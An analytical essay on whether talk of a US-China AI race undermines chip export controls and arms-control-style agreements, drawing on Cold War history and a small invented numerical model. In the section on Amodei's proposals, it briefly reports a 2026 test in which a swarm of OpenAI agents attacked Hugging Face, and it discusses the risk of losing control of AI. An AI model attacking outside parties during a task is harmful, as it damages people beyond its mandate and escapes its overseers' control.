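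Wording still matters because it affects how a rival interprets an ambiguous act. A chip control looks different when officials describe it as keeping processors out of Chinese weapons than when they present it as a step towards global dominance. This is a reason to describe the controls narrowly, as Elizabeth Warren does, but careful wording would not necessarily make them harmless. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes an escalation made up entirely of actions, in which American controls and Chinese responses have a "snowball effect" and a cornered China looks for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

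Some rivalry would also continue even if nobody talked about a race. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first to build sufficiently advanced AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. A government that holds this belief has a reason to race whatever its rival says, because the rival's capabilities threaten it. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. If he is right, less talk of a race from Washington might delay one but could hardly rule it out.

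Arbel and Tokson argue that American speed could also hasten China's progress even without fear, because knowledge about AI leaks to competitors. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company revealed little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who accelerates may pull its rivals along. They concede that leads have lasted for decades in a few fields where the know-how is in factories, such as the extreme ultraviolet lithography that ASML sells. Their argument is therefore much stronger against racing to build models than against withholding chipmaking machines.

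Sarah Kreps accepts that uncertainty is dangerous but sees it as a reason to develop AGI faster. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, she argues that the danger comes largely from the long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when governments are most likely to miscalculate. Moving faster would shorten that period. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already causing companies to cut corners and could end in accidents, misuse or war. Kreps's argument also depends on AGI's arrival ending the ambiguity, which could continue if nobody agrees on what counts as AGI or can measure a rival's systems.

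### The missile gap

The usual historical precedent is the "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket built to carry a nuclear warhead as far as the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American analysts had few ways to check. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Army and Navy dissented, but officials sidelined them, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and won the presidency.

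There was a gap, but it was in America's favour. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the 1961 intelligence estimate had found exactly four Soviet missiles, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. (The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which is still fewer than the United States had.)

The United States kept building anyway, and by 1967 it had just over 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union built up as well and overtook the United States around 1970, with more than twice as many missiles as the Americans had feared a decade earlier. The Bulletin mainly objects that the rapid American buildup hastened the present situation, in which a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

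The missile gap fits much of this mechanism. Soviet boasts that nobody could check led to a real American build-up, and the Soviet Union later acquired the force it had pretended to have. But critics of AI race talk cast America as the boaster, and their argument needs China to be the one that overreacts. The build-up also continued after the truth was known, since most of the American missiles entered service after Kennedy's officials knew there was no gap. Arbel and Tokson could reply that the dilemma had become self-sustaining by then, while someone who thinks words matter little could reply that the Air Force, Congress and ordinary distrust of Moscow would have produced the missiles regardless. The missile gap doesn't settle which of them is right.

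The Bulletin's other example, the atomic bomb, is less helpful to the critics. Many of the physicists who urged the United States to build one feared that Germany would get there first, but Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. The Manhattan Project took up 0.4 per cent of America's national output in 1944, and its secrets helped Soviet spies speed up the Soviet bomb. Yet the Bulletin judges that the physicists were "surely right" to push for the project in 1942, given how little they knew about the German programme. If Germany had been building a bomb, keeping quiet about it could have been disastrous. The article therefore recommends better intelligence about rivals and a sober assessment of it, rather than silence. The Manhattan Project was also secret, so its supporters needed a private fear of Germany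 but no public story about a race.

### Crowding out rules at home

Race talk could do harm even if nobody in Beijing listened. When a legislator proposes a safety rule, an opponent can say that it will slow American companies and let China win. If losing means subjugation, almost no ordinary benefit of a rule justifies even a small delay. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every month gained does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk.

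Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that the case for putting speed ahead of regulation fails even when judged by national security. That case depends on the assumptions that a lead will last, that rules slow companies down a great deal, and that the speed gained outweighs the safety lost. He disputes the first assumption by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is a rough measure, because scores bunch together once a test becomes easy, and a small gap in scores can hide a larger one in practical ability. He disputes the second by arguing that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, and much of his evidence comes from environmental regulation. That comparison is reasonable for liability rules, but less so for a rule that forbids a company to release its best model.

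The standard example of crowding out is SB 1047, a California bill of 2024. According to Transformer, it was the first American proposal to make companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models regardless of how risky their uses were, which has little to do with China. The campaign shows that opponents of regulation find the race argument useful, but not that the argument decided the outcome.

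In 2025 the race argument failed to save a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The House of Representatives passed the ban, which a trade association leader called "important in the race against China", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

The federal executive provides better evidence for the critics, although some of it is weaker than it first appears. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day in office, the same day that DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks later said R1 had shown that Trump was right to revoke the order, but this was a justification after the fact. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has been more explicit. When he ordered the military to adopt AI more widely, he said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment",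 where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns about this kind of shift in the risks officials will accept. If the military relies on AI that does not work well enough, adversaries can exploit the flaws, and a policy meant to strengthen the country makes it more vulnerable.

Abiri thinks the same reasoning has reduced international efforts on AI to "toothless declarations of principle". One contributor to a Cambridge anthology, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, states proposition B plainly, saying that leaders who believe in a life-or-death race will follow a single rule: "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

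The critics' conclusion doesn't follow as directly from the domestic cases as they suggest. The complaint about SB 1047 was that California would restrain its own companies while China's carried on. A limit that bound both the United States and China, and that each could verify, would answer that complaint. Someone who opposed the bill only because of China should welcome such a limit. Many opponents would not, which suggests that they had other reasons for disliking regulation and cited China because it was the most persuasive one.

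### Who tells the story

*When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies and investors have used the race narrative. Several of the cases involve people who stood to gain. One of the four co-authors summarised the findings for Transformer.

| Who | What they said | What they sought or received |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Sought billions of dollars in government funding |
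| Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook, 2018 | Restricting innovation would leave America behind Chinese competitors | Sought lighter regulation after a privacy scandal |
| Alexandr Wang, Scale AI | China was spending three times as much as America on AI | Received a $249 million defence deal in 2022 |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | Either America owns AI or China and Russia do | Received defence contracts worth up to $10 billion |
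| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The free world's survival was at stake | Founded a hedge fund that now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion |

OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the government on the AI action plan and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Using a single threat to justify everything a company wants warrants some suspicion. One intelligence official who looked into Altman's claim of a Chinese Manhattan Project concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

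People who have a financial interest in talk of an AI race may still be right that there is one. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* attributes commercial motives to some defence contractors and their investors, but finds that Altman and Amodei expressed a deep conviction in their early writings that AI is a winner-take-all game. The contracts also don't show that the rhetoric worked. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but ChatGPT was released during that period and would have interested generals regardless of what Palantir said.

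It is also unclear how much the race narrative depended on industry promoting it. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that state actors and policy pundits have largely driven the similar idea of an AI cold war, because they see AI's military uses as vital to national security. These officials had reasons for concern that did not come from companies, including China's published aim of leading the world in AI by 2030.

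The promoters don't all want the same policies, and some of them care a great deal about safety. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two research organisations, RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about AI and China. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, was among the officials behind the chip controls of October 2022. Transformer discloses in its article that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is its main funder, so the foundation has funded both the critique and part of what it criticises.

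According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, policy discussions in 2021 and 2022 began with preventing anyone from misusing advanced AI, and only later narrowed to China. The narrower focus appealed to people worried about safety because it could win support for chip restrictions that a general warning about AI could not. But they could not control who used the argument next. When Andreessen Horowitz said that safety testing would make the United States fall behind China, anyone who had helped persuade Washington that falling behind would be a catastrophe was badly placed to object.

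## The case for denying and bargaining at once, and the Cold War record

Some supporters of denying chips to China think this is compatible with reaching an agreement with it. The Cold War is their obvious precedent. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies withheld technology from the Soviet bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. In the same period, Washington and Moscow signed a series of major arms agreements. The modern plans differ in whom they would deny chips to and what would happen to the controls once China signed an agreement.

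### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt, who chaired the 2021 commission on AI; and Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale AI. They expect fear of sabotage to keep governments from trying to dominate others with AI. If one country tries, they argue, its rivals will sabotage the project by hacking it or possibly by bombing its data centres. They call this arrangement MAIM, after MAD, the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already exists because large AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

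They also propose that countries use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces, and that they keep AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors.

This offers an answer to proposition B, the claim that belief in a race prevents agreed limits, without requiring anyone to give up the belief. A government could be convinced that whoever builds the first superintelligence wins everything and still hold back, because its rival believes the same and would attack if it pushed ahead. But no one has agreed how much progress is too much, and two governments that draw the line in different places could end up in a war neither expected. The threat of attack also weakens as countries protect their data centres better.

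Hendrycks and colleagues aim their denial at rogue actors, which is easier to combine with diplomacy than denying chips to China itself. The superpowers cooperated on a similar kind of denial after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The following year, the Soviet Union, the United States and five other nuclear exporters met in London to agree on rules for such sales. The Soviet Union helped to restrict these exports while it was itself the main target of a separate denial coalition.

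### Treaties that shut outsiders out

Other writers would put the denial into a treaty. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The chemical convention already penalises countries that stay out by barring members from selling them certain listed chemicals.

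The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, applied this idea to chips in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead the coalition. Members would promise not to build superintelligence, and only they could own or operate chips and chip factories that might lead to it if left unsupervised. They would also have to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to stop outsiders from building it. This goes further than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose nuclear members promise not to help other countries get the bomb. The draft's reason is that superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal.

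Under this plan, the chip controls would give China a reason to sign, and once it signed, it would help enforce them against everybody else. Fear of China could hardly hold together a coalition that included China, so members would have to turn away customers because they feared the technology. If they did, proposition A, the claim that enforcement depends on belief in a race, would be false. But no coalition has yet given up much revenue for that reason. The draft is also least convincing about a nuclear-armed country that refuses to join. "Reasonable measures" against China would look very much like the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

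### What Amodei proposes

Amodei's position is easy to misreport because he has set it out in two essays with different emphases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, he called on the industry to slow down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. He proposed three steps:

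1. Companies give outside evaluators the access of employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

He adds that the steps need not come strictly in that order and that some may be much harder than others.

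In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He argues that these controls make the slowdown possible by protecting the American lead. According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party.

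Bauschard, who writes about education and debate, objects that Amodei never says what a lead consists of, since one country might have the best model while the other has more robots and factories. The objection is fair, because Amodei's plan uses the lead to determine how fast AI development should go. Bauschard is less fair in accusing Amodei of forgetting, whenever China comes up, that AI might escape human control. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that the Chinese projects would run that risk.

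The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), appeared on 30 November and is mostly about American legislation. It restates the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and Amodei applauds the new hotline for AI incidents in a footnote. But he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. The essay backs three chip bills, the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei answers the objection that China will overtake a careful America by arguing that there are other ways to restrain China and that the American lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions.

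A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China. This is hard to reconcile with "undesirable", unless he had meant only a pause by one country. Either way, he wants to maintain export controls during negotiations, and his phrase about holding the line suggests that he would not trade them away.

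In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the law and philosophy scholars Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will never sign a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of holding China back, which they call throttling, to win a deal that binds both countries. This threat works only if the United States will relent once China agrees. Amodei needs the controls to last, because they protect the lead that allows for caution. The same chip restriction can't fully serve both purposes.

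The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would begin with bargaining. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Eli Lifland says the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. The United States would resume work and try to slow China down only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown. No plausible American lead is that long, so using that lead to slow down isn't enough.

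Chinese officials immediately noticed the combination in Amodei's plan. Stan reports that the commerce ministry called his September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The Global Times article that People's Daily Online republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) attributed the whole proposal to Anthropic's fear of competition. But Beijing risked nothing by criticising a businessman's essay, and it agreed to the dialogue on AI in the same month. The Soviet Union also signed treaties during the decades when it was complaining about American trade restrictions.

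### How CoCom worked

The United States and its west European allies founded CoCom. Japan joined in 1952, and CoCom had 17 members by the end. Officials met in a building belonging to the American embassy in Paris and kept lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and industrial goods with military uses. Each government enforced the lists through its own export laws. CoCom was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc could ask for an exception, which any other member could veto.

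Reluctant allies had reasons to comply besides fear of Moscow. The Battle Act, an American law of 1951, threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, although presidents always avoided carrying out the threat against an ally. American troops also protected most of the members.

But it was an important one. The lists grew during the Korean War, and after Stalin died and the fighting ended, the members shortened them in 1954 and again in 1958. They had also agreed to refuse Chinese buyers goods that Soviet buyers could have. Britain, which wanted the trade, dropped this "China differential" on its own in 1957, and most of the others soon followed. The United States kept its embargo on China until 1971. This history fits a moderate version of A, in which members give up more trade when they are more frightened. But the coalition lasted through the calmer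 years with shorter lists.

The United States was partly responsible for weakening the controls. In 1972 the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union 164 machines for grinding tiny ball bearings. Critics later blamed the sale for making Soviet missiles more accurate. By the late 1970s the United States was asking for more exceptions than any other member.

### What the superpowers signed meanwhile

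| Agreement | What it restricted | How each government could check |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Nothing; it linked the two capitals by teleprinter | No need to check |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Fallout samples, satellites and other remote sensors |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, May 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles, at first to two sites each | Satellites and radar |
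| SALT I interim agreement, May 1972 | The number of launchers for long-range missiles, for five years | Satellites |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, December 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Inspectors on site, as well as satellites |

The overlap between CoCom and Cold War treaties proves little more than that denial and agreement can coexist. CoCom existed for almost the whole Cold War, so any treaty was bound to coincide with it. A more informative question is whether periods of stricter export controls also produced more agreements.

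For much of the Cold War, export controls loosened when arms control advanced and tightened when it stalled. The arms agreements of 1972 came during détente, when the Americans were loosening controls. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter tightened them, stopped supporting CoCom exceptions for Soviet buyers and asked the Senate to shelve SALT II, which he had signed six months earlier. The superpowers signed no major arms treaty until 1987. The most likely explanation is that hostility encouraged enforcement and discouraged agreement, which is roughly what someone who thinks states must choose between denial and bargaining would predict. Even so, both governments mostly kept to the limits in SALT II until 1986, although the treaty never came into force.

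How leaders talked seems to have mattered too. Kennedy had won office while warning of a missile gap. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, he gave a speech at American University that asked Americans to reconsider their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. The hotline agreement followed ten days later and the test ban in August. Kennedy reached both agreements while leaving CoCom's trade controls in place, so in at least this case a leader could change the public story about the contest without giving up the controls.

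The INF Treaty is the best example of one policy combining pressure and bargaining. In December 1979 the NATO allies decided to station 572 new American missiles in Europe from 1983, and to offer Moscow talks about such weapons in the meantime. When the first missiles reached West Germany, Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned to arms talks in 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev came to power that March, and the eventual treaty scrapped the new American missiles along with a larger number of Soviet ones. How much the deployment contributed, compared with Gorbachev, is disputed. But NATO could trade its missiles away because it was willing to do without them, which favours Goldstein and Salib's approach over Amodei's.

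### The pipeline that the allies built anyway

The 1982 quarrel over a Soviet gas pipeline shows that a tense period can do little to unite a coalition. West European companies had contracts to supply pipes, turbines and compressors for the pipeline, which would run about 4,500 kilometres and bring Siberian gas to western Europe. European banks would lend the Soviet Union much of the money. Unemployment was high and factories needed the orders. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, European governments also wanted fuel from outside the Middle East. The Reagan administration thought the pipeline would earn Moscow hard currency and make Europe dependent on Soviet gas.

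In December 1981 the Polish government imposed martial law to crush the Solidarity trade union. Reagan blamed Moscow and banned American companies from exporting oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The ban affected the pipeline because the European turbines used rotors from General Electric. The American manufacturer Caterpillar also lost sales of pipe-laying machines to its Japanese competitor Komatsu. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies that made American designs under licence. European manufacturers would have to break signed contracts to comply.

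Their governments refused. The British government of Margaret Thatcher, Reagan's closest ally, ordered four companies in Britain to ignore the ban. France compelled Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. When a Soviet ship loaded the first of them at Le Havre in August, the United States barred the subsidiary from receiving American goods and technology. The Europeans also pointed out that Reagan had lifted his predecessor's grain embargo in 1981, so he was letting American farmers sell to the Soviet Union while telling European engineering firms to stop. In November he dropped the sanctions in return for little more than joint studies of East-West trade and a promise to strengthen CoCom. France said it was not a party even to that agreement. The pipeline was carrying gas to western Europe by 1984.

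Relations with Moscow were worse that year than for most of the previous two decades, yet the coalition split. This doesn't refute A, because A isn't the claim that the belief is enough. But the episode is evidence against the hope that frightening Washington will hold allies to the chip controls. The Europeans also feared the Soviet army, but they didn't think a gas pipeline made it stronger, and most pipeline equipment of this kind wasn't on CoCom's lists. They kept enforcing the lists they had agreed to throughout the quarrel. The licences for H200 chips are open to a complaint like the one the Europeans made about American grain.

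The sanctions didn't stop negotiations either. Eleven days after Reagan extended the ban, American and Soviet delegations opened talks in Geneva on reducing long-range nuclear weapons. The talks didn't produce a treaty until 1991.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the year of the INF Treaty

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by the electronics giant Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four very large milling machines. They could cut metal along nine axes at once, accurately enough to shape quiet submarine propellers. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled them. CoCom's rules forbade the sale, so Toshiba Machine's export papers described much simpler equipment. The machines arrived at a Leningrad shipyard in 1982 and 1983.

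CoCom had no inspectors to detect the deal. Late in 1985 Hitori Kumagai, who had worked for the trading company that helped arrange it, wrote to CoCom's headquarters in Paris. Japan's trade ministry asked Toshiba Machine about the allegation and accepted its denial. The Americans kept pressing, Norwegian police found supporting evidence, and the story became public in the spring of 1987.

Members of Congress responded by smashing a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers on the Capitol lawn, and on 30 June the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban imports from the offending companies. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned the next day. Japan tightened its export law and lengthened prison sentences for violations. In January 1988 senior officials of the CoCom countries agreed to enforce the rules more strictly while removing less important goods from the lists. That August the United States enacted sanctions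 milder than those the Senate had first approved.

Meanwhile, Reagan and Gorbachev were completing the INF Treaty, which they signed on 8 December 1987. The Senate approved it the following May by 93 votes to 5. Nearly all the senators who had wanted to punish Toshiba for arming the Soviet Union were thus willing to ratify a treaty with it less than a year later.

This is the strongest evidence in the Cold War record against the forced choice. The illegal sale took place in the most frightening years of the 1980s, and the crackdown came during a thaw. If enforcement simply followed fear, the order should have been the other way round. Fear of Moscow was only one cause of the crackdown. Many Americans were already angry about Japan's enormous trade surplus, and some of the senators had manufacturers at home who would have welcomed seeing Toshiba shut out. The machines also probably did less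 damage than politicians claimed, because the Soviet navy had begun to launch quieter submarines before they arrived. A scandal with a culprit can strengthen enforcement more than general alarm about a rival does, and the Nvidia scandal may have done so in 2026.

Later events are better evidence for A. As the Soviet bloc collapsed, members cut the lists drastically in 1990 and 1991, and they closed CoCom in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, lets each government make its own decisions and gives nobody a veto. The controls had lasted through several thaws but ended after the threat disappeared, though that threat had also been the main reason for having them.

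### When bargaining failed

On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan for controlling atomic energy to a United Nations commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, beginning with uranium mines. It would send inspectors into every country, and no great power could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place.

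Soviet diplomats replied five days later that governments should instead ban and destroy atomic weapons, which only America had, before discussing controls. Stalin would not open his country to foreign inspectors while the Americans kept a monopoly, and the Americans would not disarm on a promise alone. In July the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. On 1 August President Truman signed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped to make the first bomb. The plan won the commission's approval in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

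The 1946 precedent is awkward for anyone who wants to negotiate from a commanding lead, as Aschenbrenner does. America alone had the atomic bomb, which many people thought decisive. It denied the technology to every other country and offered the Soviet Union a deal. The Soviet Union saw an offer to freeze it in second place and built its own bomb as fast as it could. Perhaps no offer would have worked, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in 1945 and had spies inside the American one. But the spying is also a warning about denial, because the secrets America was trying to keep had already been stolen.

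The Biological Weapons Convention failed in a different way. It banned members from developing or stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, a month before SALT I, and within about two years Soviet officials had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them on weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

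In the spring of 1972 the same Soviet leaders signed one agreement that they would largely observe and another that they would violate on a huge scale. The mood between the superpowers was the same in both cases, but the Americans could see missile silos and couldn't see inside a laboratory. B leaves out the possibility that rivals, whatever they believe about a race, may refuse limits or cheat on them because nobody can check compliance.

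### What carries over to chips

Verifying limits on AI looks more like verifying limits on biological weapons than limits on missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union could count launchers under SALT I because satellites could see silos and submarines under construction, and the agreement banned both countries from hiding them. A vaccine factory can also grow anthrax, and the use of a data centre is just as ambiguous. The Cold War record therefore gives little reason for optimism about AI limits that depend on trust, but more about limits on hardware, if governments can find a way to count chips.

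The agreements also followed either frightening events or rough equality between the two sides. The hotline and the test ban came soon after the Cuban missile crisis, during which messages between Moscow and Washington had taken hours to arrive. America was still far ahead in long-range missiles in 1963, but neither agreement limited the size of the arsenals. Limits on numbers came only after the Soviet Union had caught up. If AI follows the same pattern, a scare might produce warnings, hotlines and bans on particular practices while America leads, but China would agree to limit its total computing power only when it no longer felt behind. This prediction is close to Goldstein and Salib's view and almost the opposite of Aschenbrenner's. The Hugging Face incident frightened Amodei, but it was an accident in an American company's test and, unlike the missile crisis, did not raise fears of war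 in Beijing or Washington.

The Cold War differed from the AI case in a still more basic way, because CoCom withheld machine tools and computers while the treaties limited tests and missiles. A Soviet leader could sign SALT I without asking for machine tools, and American negotiators could agree to freeze their launchers without consulting CoCom. With AI, an agreement would most likely limit the same chips that America denies to China.

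Suppose, for illustration, that American developers have ten units of computing power and Chinese developers have two. A freeze at current levels would preserve a fivefold American lead, and China would see it much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. An equal cap of five units would make America switch off half its chips and allow China to grow, but the export controls would still keep China below the cap, so its negotiators would ask to buy the missing three units. If America sold them, it would give up much of what its controls were meant to deny. If it refused, China would have to accept a nominally equal limit while America kept two and a half times as much computing power. Either way, the controls would become part of the negotiation, which CoCom's lists never were in the arms talks.

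That gives the Americans something valuable to offer, as the new missiles in Europe did in the 1980s. It could also help to enforce a treaty, because a member that cheated would lose its supply of chips, whereas nobody could cut off the Soviet supply of missiles. But America can't take back chips it has delivered, and a chipmaking machine may work for decades. If China received chips and machines and then broke the agreement, the coalition would have strengthened the rival it was created to hold back. The Americans would want China to comply before they relaxed the controls, and the Chinese would want the chips before they accepted the limits, which is the same dispute over who goes first that sank the Baruch Plan.

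## How the size of the perceived prize affects enforcement and agreement

The Cold War offers too few cases to show how frightened an ally must be before it gives up trade, or how good a prize must look before a government cheats on a treaty. A small model can at least show how the two questions are related. Its numbers are invented to make the logic easy to follow and are not estimates.

### When an ally enforces

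Suppose an ally expects to lose *V* if China wins the race. By enforcing the export controls, it lowers the chance of that by *q* and gives up sales worth *c*. It enforces if the expected benefit at least covers the cost:

*qV* ≥ *c*

Let *q* be 0.05, meaning that this ally's enforcement cuts China's chance of winning by five percentage points, and let the lost sales, *c*, be worth 3. If the ally puts *V* at 100, it gains 5 by enforcing and loses 3 in sales, so it enforces. If its estimate of *V* falls to 40, it gains only 2 by enforcing, so it goes back to selling. The ally enforces only when its estimate of *V* is above *c*/*q*, which is 60 here.

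This is proposition A, the claim that enforcement depends on belief in a race, but fear is only one of the three quantities that determine it. With *V* at 40, the ally would still enforce if someone paid it 1 in compensation, or if *q* were 0.075. *q* is high for a supplier without competitors and near zero for a company whose customers can easily buy elsewhere. If *q* were 0.01, the ally would need to put *V* at 300 to enforce.

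Allies can also counter the temptation to leave enforcement to others. Suppose three allies each put *V* at 40. Enforcement by any one of them costs it 3 and is worth 2 to each ally, or 6 in all. All three would gain if they all enforced, but none will enforce alone. They could bind one another, as CoCom's members did with their lists and vetoes. A frightening enough story has the same effect without an agreement, because it makes enforcement worthwhile for each ally separately. So A is most plausible when allies have no other way to hold one another to the controls.

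### When a rival keeps an agreement

Now suppose the United States and China have agreed to limit AI, and one of them is thinking of cheating. Mutual restraint is worth *R* to it, and winning by undetected cheating is worth *W*. If the other side catches it, which happens with probability *d*, the agreement collapses into an open race worth *P*. The government keeps the agreement if

*R* ≥ (1 − *d*)*W* + *dP*

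which means that the chance of detection must be at least

*d* = (*W* − *R*) / (*W* − *P*)

With *R* at 30, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Value of winning by cheating (*W*) | Detection needed if an open race is worth 0 | Detection needed if an open race is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 11% |
| 60 | 50% | 27% |
| 100 | 70% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 92% |

The race narrative raises *V* and *W* together, because the more the winner gains, the more everyone else has to lose. In the middle column, when both are 100, the ally enforces the export controls, but the agreement needs inspectors who would catch 70 per cent of cheating. When both are 40, inspectors need to catch only 25 per cent, but the ally goes back to selling.

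Both halves of the original claim follow from this, but proposition B, that belief in a race prevents agreed limits, holds only in a weaker form than usual. A bigger prize makes an agreement harder to keep but not impossible, because the detection rate needed stays below 100 per cent for any finite *W*. The ally already enforces at 60, so exaggerating the prize by raising both values from 60 to 100 adds nothing to enforcement and raises the detection rate needed from 50 to 70 per cent. Whether governments could detect 70 per cent of cheating depends on how well they can monitor chips and data centres.

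### Fear of the technology

The last column of the table adds a different fear, that an open race ends in a catastrophe such as people losing control of AI. If the chance of this is one in four and the catastrophe is worth −200, the value of the race falls from 0 to −50. With *W* at 100, the detection needed drops from 70 per cent to about 47, and the ally, which still puts *V* at 100, keeps enforcing.

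Fear of the rival therefore makes successful cheating more attractive, while fear of the technology makes getting caught worse. A secret project might also end in catastrophe. If the chance of that is one in ten, *W* falls from 100 to 70 and the threshold falls to 33 per cent. If the chance is about 23 per cent, cheating is worth no more than restraint, even with no risk of detection.

Fear of the technology might also help to sustain the controls. An ally that thinks its enforcement makes the catastrophe one percentage point less likely gains another 2, so an ally with *V* at 40 now gains 4 and enforces. This benefit exists only if denying China chips makes a catastrophe less likely overall. An ally that expects American companies to take the same risks a few months earlier does not get this benefit.

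Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes the prize is enormous also has reason to fear the race. Losing control of an AI system that could overpower a superpower's army would be terrible. Such a system would give a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when, in theory, control is most likely to fail. Politicians who talk about the race usually mention only the prize.

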